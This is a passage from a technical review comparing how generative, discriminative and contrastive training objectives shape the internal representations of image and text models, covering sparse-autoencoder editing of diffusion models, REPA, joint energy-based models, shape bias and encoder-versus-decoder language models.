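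These probes were whole image classifiers applied to the noisy picture, so they don't measure anything about the diffusion network's layers. But because some of the information is already in the input, claims that a concept emerges inside the network at the first step need care. The network still turns a layout that is barely recoverable from the noisy grid into one that a linear probe can easily recover. When Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg looked for the main object at the fifth step, the Dice score was 0.15 in the autoencoder's own activations and 0.84 in the diffusion network.

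### Moving objects

In the same study, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg tested whether the network uses the information their probes decode. They shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction, then adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same. They made these adjustments in the second half of the U-Net during the first five denoising steps, then let generation continue normally.

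The edits usually moved the object. Over 1,855 edits, the median Dice score between the requested outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69. The original picture already scored 0.46 against the requested outline, because a large object overlaps its shifted copy. Shifting the depth map in the same way reduced the median depth error from 1.02 to 0.63. These are substantial causal effects, but the edits fell well short of full control, and the study did not measure how much else in the picture changed. The concept was also spread across layers, since depth edits worked better when applied to every attention layer than when applied to only some.

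Tinaz and colleagues edited images using named sparse features at the bottleneck only. To move an object, they strengthened its features in one quarter of the image and suppressed them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a single feature, such as one for cartoons, at every position. They counted a style edit as a success if it raised the image's similarity to the target style, as measured by CLIP. They measured side effects with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is 0 for identical images.

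| Stage of generation | Object in the chosen quarter (chance 25%) | Style edits that raised similarity | Average rise in similarity | Change to the whole picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Early edits controlled the layout but not the style, and attempts to change the style rearranged the whole scene. In the middle stage the layout was mostly fixed, and adding the cartoon feature made the same scene look like a cartoon. Late edits changed little beyond fine texture. The success rates for style are less impressive than they look, because any rise in similarity counts as a success, and a random change would presumably raise it about half the time. The average rise shows the advantage of the middle stage more clearly.

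The stages are harder to compare because the edits differed in strength. To move objects, Tinaz and colleagues set the strength to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late one. They chose a high early value because weaker edits did not work reliably, perhaps because skip connections carried unedited information around the bottleneck. A stronger middle edit might have moved more objects, although the middle edits already distorted the picture. Like the table, the probes show the layout settling early.

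A named feature may also cover only part of a concept. The bottleneck autoencoders explained about 50% to 63% of the variance in the activations, depending on the stage and the number of active features. An edit leaves in place whatever the unexplained variance encodes.

### Editing with sparse features in newer models

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply sparse autoencoders to the intermediate layers of a modern text-to-image model. They studied SDXL Turbo, a U-Net that can generate an image in one to four steps, and decomposed the updates from four of its 11 attention-based blocks. To measure the effect of features, they generated two pictures from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig and a bunny with big eyes. They then replaced some of the bunny's features with some of the pig's while the bunny picture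 was forming.

In eight of nine kinds of edit, sparse features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than single neurons or whole activations did for the same amount of change to the picture. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often moved elsewhere instead. Transferring whole activations also worked well, and sparse edits approached the same result as the number of transferred features grew. The main advantage of sparse features is therefore finer control, since a user can insert part of a concept.

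The most useful features for changing objects and details came from one upsampling block, and those for changing colour, material, background and style came from the next. Bottleneck features had little effect, whereas Tinaz and colleagues achieved an 80% success rate through the bottleneck of an older model. The tests differ too much to resolve this discrepancy. Two pictures that start from the same noise and have nearly the same prompt probably share a layout already, so this benchmark barely tests features for layout.

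The blocks follow an order similar to that of the steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with composition first and style later. A model that generates in one step has to do within its layers what another model can spread over many steps. Features that Surkov and colleagues learned from one-step generation in SDXL Turbo also worked in the ordinary multi-step SDXL model without retraining. This suggests that layers and steps are partly interchangeable, although SDXL Turbo was distilled from SDXL and may have inherited its features.

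*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) brought single-feature editing to diffusion transformers. Each feature in its index is paired with the 64 image patches that activate it most. A user types a request such as "red dress", and the image-text encoder SigLIP 2 finds the feature whose patches match best. The method can first subtract the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress" so that the search doesn't return a feature for dresses in general. It then adds the chosen feature's direction at every step, but only at the positions where the dress is.

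On a benchmark of 1,000 edits, one feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement from a stronger comparison method. That method used activations from a picture that already showed the requested change, which a user would not normally have. So for a colour, material or texture, a single direction can produce most of the improvement possible from adding activations. The 86% figure is inflated because the researchers picked the best strength separately for every edit and used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the results.

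Stronger edits can spoil the rest of the picture even when they are applied only inside the target region, because attention spreads their effect to other positions. In one example, doubling the strength brought the dress no closer to the request but nearly doubled the change outside the dress. Subtracting "dress" from the request improved the edits on average but did not consistently protect the rest of the picture. Xu and colleagues also trained 150 sparse autoencoders with different settings and found that some reconstructed activations accurately while leaving much of their dictionary unused.

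These edits are finer than the unit edits in GANs, which required groups of 20 units. They show that people can change some concepts in a generative model one at a time.

### A text encoder trained by contrast

Stable Diffusion 1 processes each prompt with CLIP's text encoder, which learned language earlier through contrastive training. In many of the diffusion network's layers, every image position attends to the encoder's output. Contrastive training may therefore have shaped some of the network's concepts, and probing with an empty prompt would not remove that influence from the weights.

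Kim and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which share an objective and are almost the same size, but differ mainly in their text encoders and training data. A classifier on the bottleneck identified pet breeds with 70.0% accuracy in version 1.5 and 56.8% in version 2.1. At the second upsampling block, the accuracies were 88.6% and 84.7%. The 13-point difference at the bottleneck is larger than many of the gaps that researchers attribute to objectives, though nobody has separated the effect of the text encoder from that of the data.

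Adding a prompt during probing had a smaller and less consistent effect. With a prompt from CLIP for each photograph, accuracy rose by 2.3 points on pet breeds and fell by 0.1 points on aircraft models.

Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion's features contain information that CLIP's image encoder lacks, perhaps the local detail preserved in the diffusion model's activations. They tested a language model that answers questions about pictures using image features from CLIP. Adding Stable Diffusion's features raised its score from 56.6 to 59.9 on one benchmark and by 1.1 points on another. Adding DINOv2's features instead lowered the score on the first benchmark to 47.0.

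### Aligning a diffusion model with a discriminative encoder

Some newer models borrow from discriminative training deliberately. Representation alignment, or REPA, trains an intermediate layer of a diffusion model to match a frozen encoder such as DINOv2. Let $h_n$ be the diffusion model's activation for patch $n$ of a noisy image, and $y_n$ the encoder's representation of the same patch in the clean image. The training loss becomes

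$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}} - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{sim}\big(g(h_n),\, y_n\big)$$

where $g$ is a small network that translates between the two representations and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Generation needs neither $g$ nor the encoder.

Yu, Kwak and colleagues introduced the method in *Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024) and reported that it made training more than 17.5 times faster. A diffusion transformer called SiT needed fewer than 400,000 training steps with the method to match the image quality it reached after 7 million steps without it.

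Kim and colleagues and Lan and colleagues found that object classes can be read from the middle of diffusion transformers trained without alignment to an encoder. If alignment helps by supplying such concepts, then, it can only supply them sooner or in a clearer form. Another explanation is that the encoder supplies spatial structure, meaning which patches of an image resemble each other and so probably belong to the same object. To draw a dog, a network needs to know which patches the dog covers as well as that the picture contains one.

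Singh, Leng and colleagues compared these explanations in *What Matters for Representation Alignment* (2025), using 27 encoders as targets. An encoder's accuracy at classifying ImageNet images was a poor predictor of how much it helped generation, and the pattern of similarities between its patches was a much better one. They then changed REPA to transfer more of that pattern, by making $g$ a convolution and normalising the encoder's features across patches, and training became faster still. The faster training is stronger evidence for spatial structure than the comparison is, because it came from changing the method, while the encoders compared differ in many ways.

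Liu, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Geometric Autoencoder for Diffusion Models*, moved the alignment from the diffusion network to the autoencoder that compresses its images. They measured image quality with FID, the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. With their autoencoder, a diffusion transformer reached an FID of 1.82 after 80 passes through ImageNet, whereas SiT had an FID of 8.61 after 1,400 passes. Alignment alone cannot explain this gap, because they also changed how the autoencoder scales its codes and adds noise to them, and used a more modern training recipe.

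In smaller experiments, they first aligned the autoencoder's features before the compression step, and a linear probe on the compressed codes identified ImageNet classes with only 20.9% accuracy. When they aligned the codes themselves, accuracy rose to 63.2%, but reconstructed images became slightly less faithful, with FID rising from 0.40 to 0.51. A compact code can hold only so much information, so making classes easier to identify may leave less room for detail.

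The same experiments make it harder to separate concepts from spatial structure. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of compressing DINOv2's features into a small target for the autoencoder. A compressor that ended in a convolution over groups of neighbouring patches preserved far more class information (75.6% probe accuracy) than one that ended in a linear layer (63.4%). Concepts and spatial structure seem closely linked in these features, so an encoder that supplies one is likely to supply some of the other.

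## One network trained at eleven points between classifying and modelling images

In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega and colleagues removed most of the differences that complicate comparisons between diffusion models and classifiers. They trained the same architecture on the same images with eleven weightings of a classification loss and a generative loss, then compared the networks with people on six tasks. They report that on every task, a network trained on a mixture of the losses resembled people more than networks trained on either loss alone. However, the purely generative network never learns which output stands for which class, which puts it at a disadvantage on some of the tasks. The experiments also provide little evidence about where in a network its concepts are.

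### The density inside a classifier

The networks are joint energy-based models (JEMs), which Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues introduced in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019). JEMs use the fact, described earlier by Dai, Lu and Wu, that adding the same quantity to all of a classifier's scores for an image leaves its class probabilities unchanged.

These scores are called logits. A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ of them, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into class probabilities:

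$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}}$$

A JEM uses the same logits to define the joint probability of an image and a label:

$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images and labels add up to 1. Summing over the labels gives the probability of the image alone:

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}}{Z}$$

Dividing $p(x,y)$ by $p(x)$ cancels $Z$ and gives the softmax formula again, so the classifier is unchanged. The log-sum-exp, $s(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, is the negative of the image's energy, so likely images have low energy.

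Suppose only two images can exist, A and B, and the classes are cat, dog and car. Both images start with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The second row of the table shows the effect of adding 3 to each of A's logits.

| Logits of image A | Sum of exponentials | Cat, dog, car | $p(\mathrm{A})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 7.4 + 2.7 + 1.0 = 11.1 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 50% |
| 5, 4, 3 | 148.4 + 54.6 + 20.1 = 223.1 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 95.3% |

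The class probabilities stay the same because all three exponentials grow by the same factor, about 20. But A's share of the total rises from 11.1 out of 22.2 to 223.1 out of 234.2. Adding 3 to the logits of both images would change nothing, since $Z$ would grow by the same factor as each image's sum of exponentials. So $p(x)$ depends on how the overall level of the logits differs between images.

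### Training with the network's own samples

Computing $Z$ for real photographs would require a sum over every possible image. Training avoids this by raising $s(x)$ for real images and lowering it for images that the network itself considers likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\,\mathrm{mean}\; s(x_{\text{real}}) + \mathrm{mean}\; s(x_{\text{sampled}})$$

Once the samples are statistically indistinguishable from real images, the two terms cancel on average and training stops changing the network.

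To draw a sample, the researchers usually start from an image in a buffer of earlier samples and change it in 20 small steps:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \lambda_t \nabla_x s(x_t) + \omega_t$$

Each step moves the image in the direction that makes it more likely and adds random noise $\omega_t$. The constant $Z$ is not needed here either, because it does not depend on $x$. The finished sample goes back into the buffer, so later runs can continue from it. Twenty steps give only approximate samples, which is one reason this kind of training is unstable.

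Chang Ortega and colleagues combine this loss with the classification loss $\mathcal{L}_D$:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_D + \alpha\, c\, \mathcal{L}_G, \qquad c = \frac{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_D \rVert}{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_G \rVert}$$

The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, a pure classifier, to 1, a pure generative model, in steps of 0.1. The factor $c$ gives the two losses gradients of equal length before $\alpha$ weights them. Without $c$, a generative gradient of length 50 and a classification gradient of length 2 would give the generative loss 25 times as much influence at $\alpha = 0.5$. Equal gradient length is only one way to define an equal mixture. Under another definition the same network would have a different $\alpha$, so a best value of 0.5 does not mean that people are half generative.

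Adding the generative loss reduces accuracy only slightly. Grathwohl and colleagues' JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network. Most of the gap came from leaving out batch normalization, which alone reduced the standard network's accuracy to 93.6%.

JEMs are much weaker as generators. The same model had an FID of 38.4, compared with about 25 for two dedicated generators of the time, and training regularly diverged and had to be restarted. Later versions take less compute and are more stable, according to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), and some replace the sampling loop with a trained generator. But *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still lists unstable training and poor image quality among JEM's weaknesses, and *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) notes that JEM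 generates worse images than dedicated models. The network at $\alpha = 1$ is therefore a weak example of generative training, and a better generator might have matched people more closely.

### Six comparisons with people

All the networks were wide residual networks, a type of convolutional network. The researchers used slightly different sizes for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of computer-rendered surfaces, but for each dataset they kept the size the same at all eleven values of $\alpha$. They trained two or three networks with different seeds for each value and reported most scores as curves.

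| Task | Measure of similarity to people | Best $\alpha$ | Results at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing distorted image patches | Choosing the patch that people find closer to the original | 0.6 | Both below the best mixture |
| Judging gloss | Correlation with people's ratings of 50 surfaces | 0.5 | Classifier ahead of generative model, both below the best mixture |
| Labelling ambiguous photographs | Match to the spread of labels that about 50 people gave each image | 0.8 | Both below the best mixture |
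| Recognising distorted images | Making errors on the same images as people | 0.5 to 0.6 | Both below the best mixture |
| Choosing between shape and texture | Shape bias (people: 96%) | Unclear | Lowest for the classifier, unreliable for the generative model |
| Finding the important parts of an image | Match to regions that people marked | 0.3 | Both below the best mixture |

The results for shape and texture are inconsistent. Chang Ortega and colleagues place the best value of $\alpha$ around 0.5 to 0.6, but they also report that shape bias rises steadily with $\alpha$ and reaches almost 0.7 in the best mixtures. If shape bias rises steadily but stays below the human value, the closest match to humans should be the most generative network that can still classify, not one in the middle.

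The purely generative network ($\alpha = 1$) is trained without labels, so nothing connects its outputs to particular classes. The researchers leave it out of part of their shape analysis for that reason. The same problem presumably affects the tests on ambiguous and distorted photographs, which also depend on the class the network chooses. Performance on those tests has to drop somewhere before $\alpha = 1$, whatever the network has learned about images. The tests support the narrower conclusion that a classifier becomes more like people when it also learns to model its inputs.

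The patch and gloss tests are fairer to the generative end because neither needs trained class outputs. For patches, the researchers measured how far apart two images were in the network's activations. The mixture at $\alpha = 0.6$ made the most human-like choices between patches. On a second test, which concerned whether people can see any difference between two patches, it scored 57.5%, just below the best ordinary classifier's 58.4%.

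For gloss, they trained a linear probe to separate glossy surfaces from matte ones and used its output as the network's gloss rating. Storrs, Anderson and Fleming had found in 2021 that a generative network predicted people's gloss ratings better than a supervised one. When the architecture was held fixed, the purely discriminative network predicted them better than the purely generative one, and a network trained on a mixture of the two objectives outperformed both of the 2021 networks. Differences in architecture may therefore explain the 2021 result. The generative network in that study, a PixelVAE, may also have been a better generative model than a JEM at $\alpha = 1$.

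### Evidence from inside the networks

The gloss experiments also provide the study's most direct evidence about internal concepts. The training images varied in lighting and in the height of surface bumps, but were labelled only as high or low gloss. A linear probe tested whether the network's final representation still contained information about lighting and bump height. Both were easiest to read from networks trained with a mixture of the losses.

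This supports part of the hypothesis that generative training produces richer representations, because adding a generative loss to a classifier made concepts absent from its labels easier to read. But these concepts were not easiest to read in the purely generative network, so training on labels apparently helped the network organise this information, even though the labels did not include it.

The probes covered only one layer, and the patch test combined activations from three stages of the network into a single distance with equal weights, so neither shows how the results vary with depth. The researchers did not look for concept units, remove any part of the network or steer its activations. Most of their evidence is about behaviour, and two networks can behave alike even if their concepts are organised differently.

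The test of important regions used attribution maps, which estimate how strongly each part of an image affects the output. The maps were scattered at $\alpha = 0$, concentrated at 0.3 on the parts of the object that people had marked, and less focused at higher values. These maps can show that the network relies on a dog's face, but not which layer or how many units represent the face.

A further limitation is that the ImageNet networks, which the researchers used for four of the six tasks, received codes from a frozen autoencoder, of the kind used in Stable Diffusion, instead of pixels. The codes alone cannot explain the differences between values of $\alpha$, because all eleven networks received the same ones. A control that used only the autoencoder also matched people less well than the mixtures did. But the autoencoder had learned its codes by reconstructing images, so even the network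 at $\alpha = 0$ depended partly on generative training. Because the autoencoder had also done some of the processing that early layers usually do, a layer-by-layer probe of the JEMs alone would miss the stage at which simple visual features form.

### Shape bias and blurred images

Shape bias had become a prominent argument for generative training three years earlier. The test for it uses images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of clocks. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture.

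In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three text-to-image models into classifiers. For the diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added noise to the test image and had the model remove it once for each class, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". They chose the class whose prompt gave the most accurate restoration. For Parti, which predicts image codes one after another, they instead computed the probability of the image given each prompt.

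Shape bias was 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, compared with 96% for people and 21% for a ResNet-50 classifier. Imagen's mistakes also matched people's more closely than any earlier model's did, with an error consistency of 0.31. Error consistency is 0 when two observers share no more errors than their accuracies would produce by chance, and 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same images.

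Jaini and colleagues acknowledged that the models differed in size, training data and input resolution. Their results show that factors other than the training objective can change shape bias substantially. CLIP, a contrastive model, had a shape bias of 57% with the usual 80 prompts and 80% with a single prompt, which is what the generative models used. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on images with diffusion-style noise reached a shape bias of 78%, although its accuracy on distorted images fell from 56% to 43%. Noise hides fine texture before it hides outlines, so a classifier that sees noisy images has to depend more on shape. Park and colleagues' comparison had already shown, with a masked network, that a generative loss does not always produce a shape preference.

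Imagen also received images of only 64×64 pixels. Shrinking an image removes fine detail, much as blurring does, so it is a form of low-pass filtering. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested whether this filtering could explain Imagen's results. They kept a large CLIP model's weights fixed and either blurred its test images or shrank them to Imagen's resolution and enlarged them again.

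| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64×64 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, images blurred | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Blurring gave CLIP, a contrastive model, a human level of shape bias and raised its error consistency above Imagen's. Wolff and colleagues suggest that this works because the human eye and early visual system also remove fine detail, especially when an image appears for only a fifth of a second, as it did in these experiments. Some of the gain in error consistency may have occurred simply because blurring lowered CLIP's accuracy to exactly the human level, since a model can reach the highest possible score only if its accuracy is close to people's.

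The reply explains Imagen's results better than those of the other two generative models. Parti received images of 256×256 pixels and Stable Diffusion images of 512×512, yet both had a shape bias above 90%, which low input resolution cannot explain. But neither matched people's errors better than ordinary CLIP did, with scores of 0.23 and 0.26, so only Imagen showed a generative advantage in error consistency.

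CLIP's shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96 without any change to its weights, so the network must already have been able to recognise objects by shape. A low shape bias therefore doesn't show that a network lacks concepts of shape, and a difference in shape bias between two networks may only reflect which cue they use when both shape and texture are available.

The JEM results avoid one of these confounds because all the ImageNet networks received images at the same resolution, and shape bias still rose with $\alpha$. The researchers also applied the sampling steps to the conflicting images before classifying them. This increased shape bias when $\alpha$ was 0.3 or higher and had a negligible effect on the pure classifier. The more generative networks evidently treat an image with a coherent outline as more likely than one with a coherent texture. Their training may have taught them to ignore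 fine detail, in which case Wolff and colleagues' explanation would partly apply to them too. Blurring the test images for all eleven networks would help to check this, because the differences in shape bias should shrink if it is true.

### Shortcuts

Texture is one example of a shortcut, a cue that usually predicts the label in training but can fail elsewhere. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares generative and discriminative classifiers on five datasets with known shortcuts or changes between training and test data. One of these, a collection of portraits, includes very few blond men, so a network can learn to predict hair colour from gender.

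The researchers trained all the models from scratch. Their generative classifiers learned $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of an input given its label, and chose the label that made the input most probable. They did best on the hard test cases of all five datasets. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, their worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for a standard classifier. On the portraits, they barely beat the best discriminative method (69.4% against 68.9%).

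Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens after a network learns the shortcut. A discriminative network can then classify most training examples confidently, so its loss on them is close to zero and it learns little more from them. A generative network still has to predict the rest of the input. On a dataset of online comments, gradients on typical examples quickly vanished in the discriminative network but not in the generative one, which is consistent with this explanation.

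The generative classifier's advantage depends on the data. In a simulation with one reliable feature, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time and 1,024 features of pure noise, a linear generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. But when the reliable feature was four times as variable, logistic regression did better on both ordinary and hard cases.

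The comparison most relevant to JEMs used three language models, which had to classify the online comments as toxic or not. The models had the same architecture and size and differed only in their loss.

| What the network learned to predict | Accuracy on ordinary comments | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| The label from the text, $p(y \mid x)$ | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The text, then the label, $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ | 91.7% | 35.4% |
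| The text from the label, $p(x \mid y)$ | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Training the network to model the text in addition to classifying it did not change how much it relied on shortcuts. This is surprising because the last two rows describe nearly the same distribution. Since $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ equals $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, two perfect models would give the same answers. With limited data, however, the network in the second row could learn a lot about the text and still base its label on a few misleading words.

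A JEM also learns $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$, yet adding the generative loss did change which cues it used. One possible reason is that a JEM computes both from the same logits, whereas the language model predicts the text and the label at different positions. The experiments also differed in their data and loss weights. Generative training can therefore add concepts to a network without changing the ones its classifications depend on.

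## Text models trained to predict the next word or to fill in missing words

Next-token prediction and masked prediction are both generative, so comparing language models trained in these two ways shows how much a network's internals can vary within generative training. Researchers can match these models unusually closely because the same transformer can switch from one objective to the other and keep all its weights. In one such experiment, a temporary switch to next-token prediction caused lasting changes in the early layers. Over the whole network, though, two runs with the same objective but different random seeds differed almost as much as runs with and without the switch.

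### What changes with the objective

The first difference is the attention mask, which determines the positions that each position can draw on. If each word in "The patient received morphine for severe pain" is one token, a next-token predictor, which has a causal mask, must predict "morphine" from "The patient received" alone. A masked-prediction model has bidirectional attention, so it can also use "for severe pain", which narrows the options a great deal. Researchers who work on text usually call a network with bidirectional attention an encoder and one with a causal mask a decoder. This kind of decoder is a complete network, unlike the decoder in MAE, which is only the part that predicts the pixels.

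The objectives also differ in how many training signals they provide per text. A document of 1,000 tokens yields about 1,000 next-token predictions, but only 150 masked predictions if the mask symbol replaces 15% of the tokens. However, each next-token prediction uses less context.

Finally, the two kinds of model predict different words at the same position. At "morphine", a next-token predictor has to output the next word, "for", so its last layers need to keep information about "morphine" only as far as it helps predict "for". A masked predictor has to output the word that belongs at that position.

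A gap between an encoder and a decoder can come from the attention mask or the readout as well as from the training objective. Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned Gemma 2, a decoder from Google, on a set of language-understanding tasks with either a causal or a bidirectional mask. The version with 2 billion parameters averaged 89.4 with the bidirectional mask and 88.6 with the best causal setup. The readout made a larger difference. With the causal mask, averaging over all positions gave 84.5, while using only the last position gave 88.6, presumably because only that position has access to the whole text.

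### What each layer keeps

In an early controlled comparison, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) examined transformers with the same architecture, data and starting weights, each trained on either next-word prediction, masked prediction or translation. The researchers sorted each layer's activations for common words into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information an activation's cluster gives about the word at that position.

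In the next-word model, this information declined from layer to layer, while information about the following word grew. In the masked model, it declined at first, then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the two phases context encoding and token reconstruction. SimMIM's last layers similarly seem to turn a description of the context back into the missing content.

They also compared whole layers using a measure related to CKA, which scores how well a linear transformation maps one network's representations onto another's. Networks trained on different objectives differed much more than networks trained on the same objective from different random starting weights. This is good evidence that training on a different task changes the representations, but the attention mask changed along with the objective and could explain some of the difference.

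Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) surveyed many more models, with much less control, in *Reading Between the Layers*. They probed every layer of 25 text models. Masked encoders did best somewhat past the middle layer. Encoders trained contrastively to match sentences did best at the last layer when the probe used a single summary token, and in early layers when it used an average over all positions. Across all the models, probes using the average peaked in early layers in 61.1% of runs, and probes using the summary token peaked in late layers in 66.8%. How performance varies with depth therefore depends partly on how researchers read each layer. The models also differed in data and training recipe, so the survey cannot show that the training objectives caused the remaining pattern.

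### Matched encoders and decoders

Two large studies from 2025 trained both kinds of model on the same data. For *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, mostly on 100 billion tokens of English web text in the same order. They then fine-tuned the models for 12 tasks. The average scores below are for the largest size, with 40% of tokens hidden in masked training.

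| Type of task | Masked prediction | Next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Marking names in a text | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Retrieving relevant documents | 80.0 | 78.7 |

The gap in question answering comes largely from one of three datasets, on which the next-token model scored 4.9 and the masked model 56.0. All the models used bidirectional attention during fine-tuning, so those trained on next-token prediction had to adapt to a new attention mask as well as a new task. They did as well as the masked models at marking names, perhaps because recognising a name depends less on the words that follow.

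Next-token prediction had the advantage early in training. After 5,000 of 42,000 steps, a next-token model with 610 million parameters scored 78.6 on classification, compared with 72.5 for its masked counterpart. By step 40,000 the masked model led by 86.4 to 83.5. The early lead is consistent with next-token models learning from every position in the text, while masked models learn only from the hidden words. Training with next-token prediction for the first quarter and masked prediction for the rest gave better results than masked prediction throughout.

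In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of encoders and decoders in six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Most pairs were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and the largest on a third of that. Within each pair, only the attention mask and the objective differed. The researchers also trained each finished model on the opposite objective for up to 50 billion more tokens. The results below are for the models with 400 million parameters.

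| Training | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Retrieval | Average on generative tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| Next-token | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Next-token, then masked | 87.6 | 41.4 | 48.4 |
| Masked, then next-token | 89.4 | 39.7 | 49.1 |

Each objective did best on its own kind of task, even against a larger model trained with the other objective. The encoder with 400 million parameters beat the decoder with 1 billion at judging sentence pairs (91.3 against 89.9), and the smaller decoder beat the larger encoder on generative tasks (53.1 against 50.7). Switching objectives late did not close the gaps. In the last row, a model that began with masked prediction still judged sentence pairs better than one trained only on next-token prediction, so the first objective seems to have had a lasting effect.

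The two studies disagree about whether an encoder should begin with next-token prediction. Weller and colleagues suggest that it helped Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues only because they trained on just 100 billion tokens, few enough that a fast start still makes a difference. The length of the second phase may also matter, because the same amount of retraining may be enough to convert a lightly trained network but not a heavily trained one. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues retrained finished next-token models for up to 22,000 steps, or about 52 billion tokens, which is about half the number used in the models' earlier training. Weller and colleagues retrained on nearly the same number of tokens, but this was only 2.5% of the earlier training.

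Weller and colleagues also tested how their models handle gender by having them choose pronouns for people in various occupations. Encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than decoders, and both chose male pronouns more often than female ones. Some of the difference between encoders and decoders could come from the test method, because encoders filled in a masked pronoun, whereas for decoders the researchers compared the probabilities of whole sentences. Like the task scores, these results are evidence about behaviour and do not show where in the network a concept is.

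### A detour through next-token prediction

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, directly compared the layers of two encoders. Both started as copies of ModernCamemBERT, a French encoder with 22 layers and 150 million parameters pretrained by masked prediction, and were trained further on biomedical text. One copy spent 10 billion tokens on next-token prediction with a causal mask, then returned to bidirectional attention and masked prediction for 1 billion tokens. The other used masked prediction throughout, with the same data, amount of training and learning-rate schedule.

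Both copies therefore began and ended as masked encoders. After fine-tuning on eight French biomedical tasks, the detour encoder had an average F1 score (which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases) of 61.6%, compared with 58.9% for the masked-only encoder. For the versions with 350 million parameters, the scores were 64.2% and 63.0%. In English, the detour raised scores by only 0.3 to 0.8 points. Touchent and de la Clergerie suggest that the English starting model had probably already learned from biomedical text, while the French one had not.

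They also inserted an invented medical fact into a long document and trained a probe, a small nonlinear classifier, on the frozen encoder's summary vector to detect whether the document contained a given fact. Overall accuracy was 62.2% for the detour encoder and 51.6% for the masked-only encoder, where guessing gives 50%, so such details were somewhat easier to read from the detour encoder's summary. Results for single document lengths are noisy, since the masked-only encoder fell to 43% on the longest documents, which is worse than guessing.

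### Separating the objective from the seed

To find where the two encoders differed, the researchers ran 500 medical texts through both, averaged each layer's activations over all positions and calculated the divergence (one minus CKA). To control for chance, they trained a second masked-only encoder with a different random seed. It received the same data in the same order and differed only in which words were hidden and in dropout, the random switching-off of activations during training.

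For each layer $\ell$, they divided the divergence caused by the detour by the divergence between the two masked-only runs:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1 - \mathrm{CKA}(\text{detour}_\ell,\ \text{masked}_\ell)}{1 - \mathrm{CKA}(\text{masked}'_\ell,\ \text{masked}_\ell)}$$

Here $\text{masked}'$ is the run with the other seed. A ratio of 1 means that the detour changed the layer no more than a new seed would. The ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7 and close to 1 in the layers above.

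Over the whole network, the detour encoder diverged from the masked-only one by 56.5%, but the two masked-only encoders, which served as the control, diverged from each other by 49.7%. Chance alone therefore produces a difference almost as large, so most of the 56.5% cannot be attributed to the training objective.

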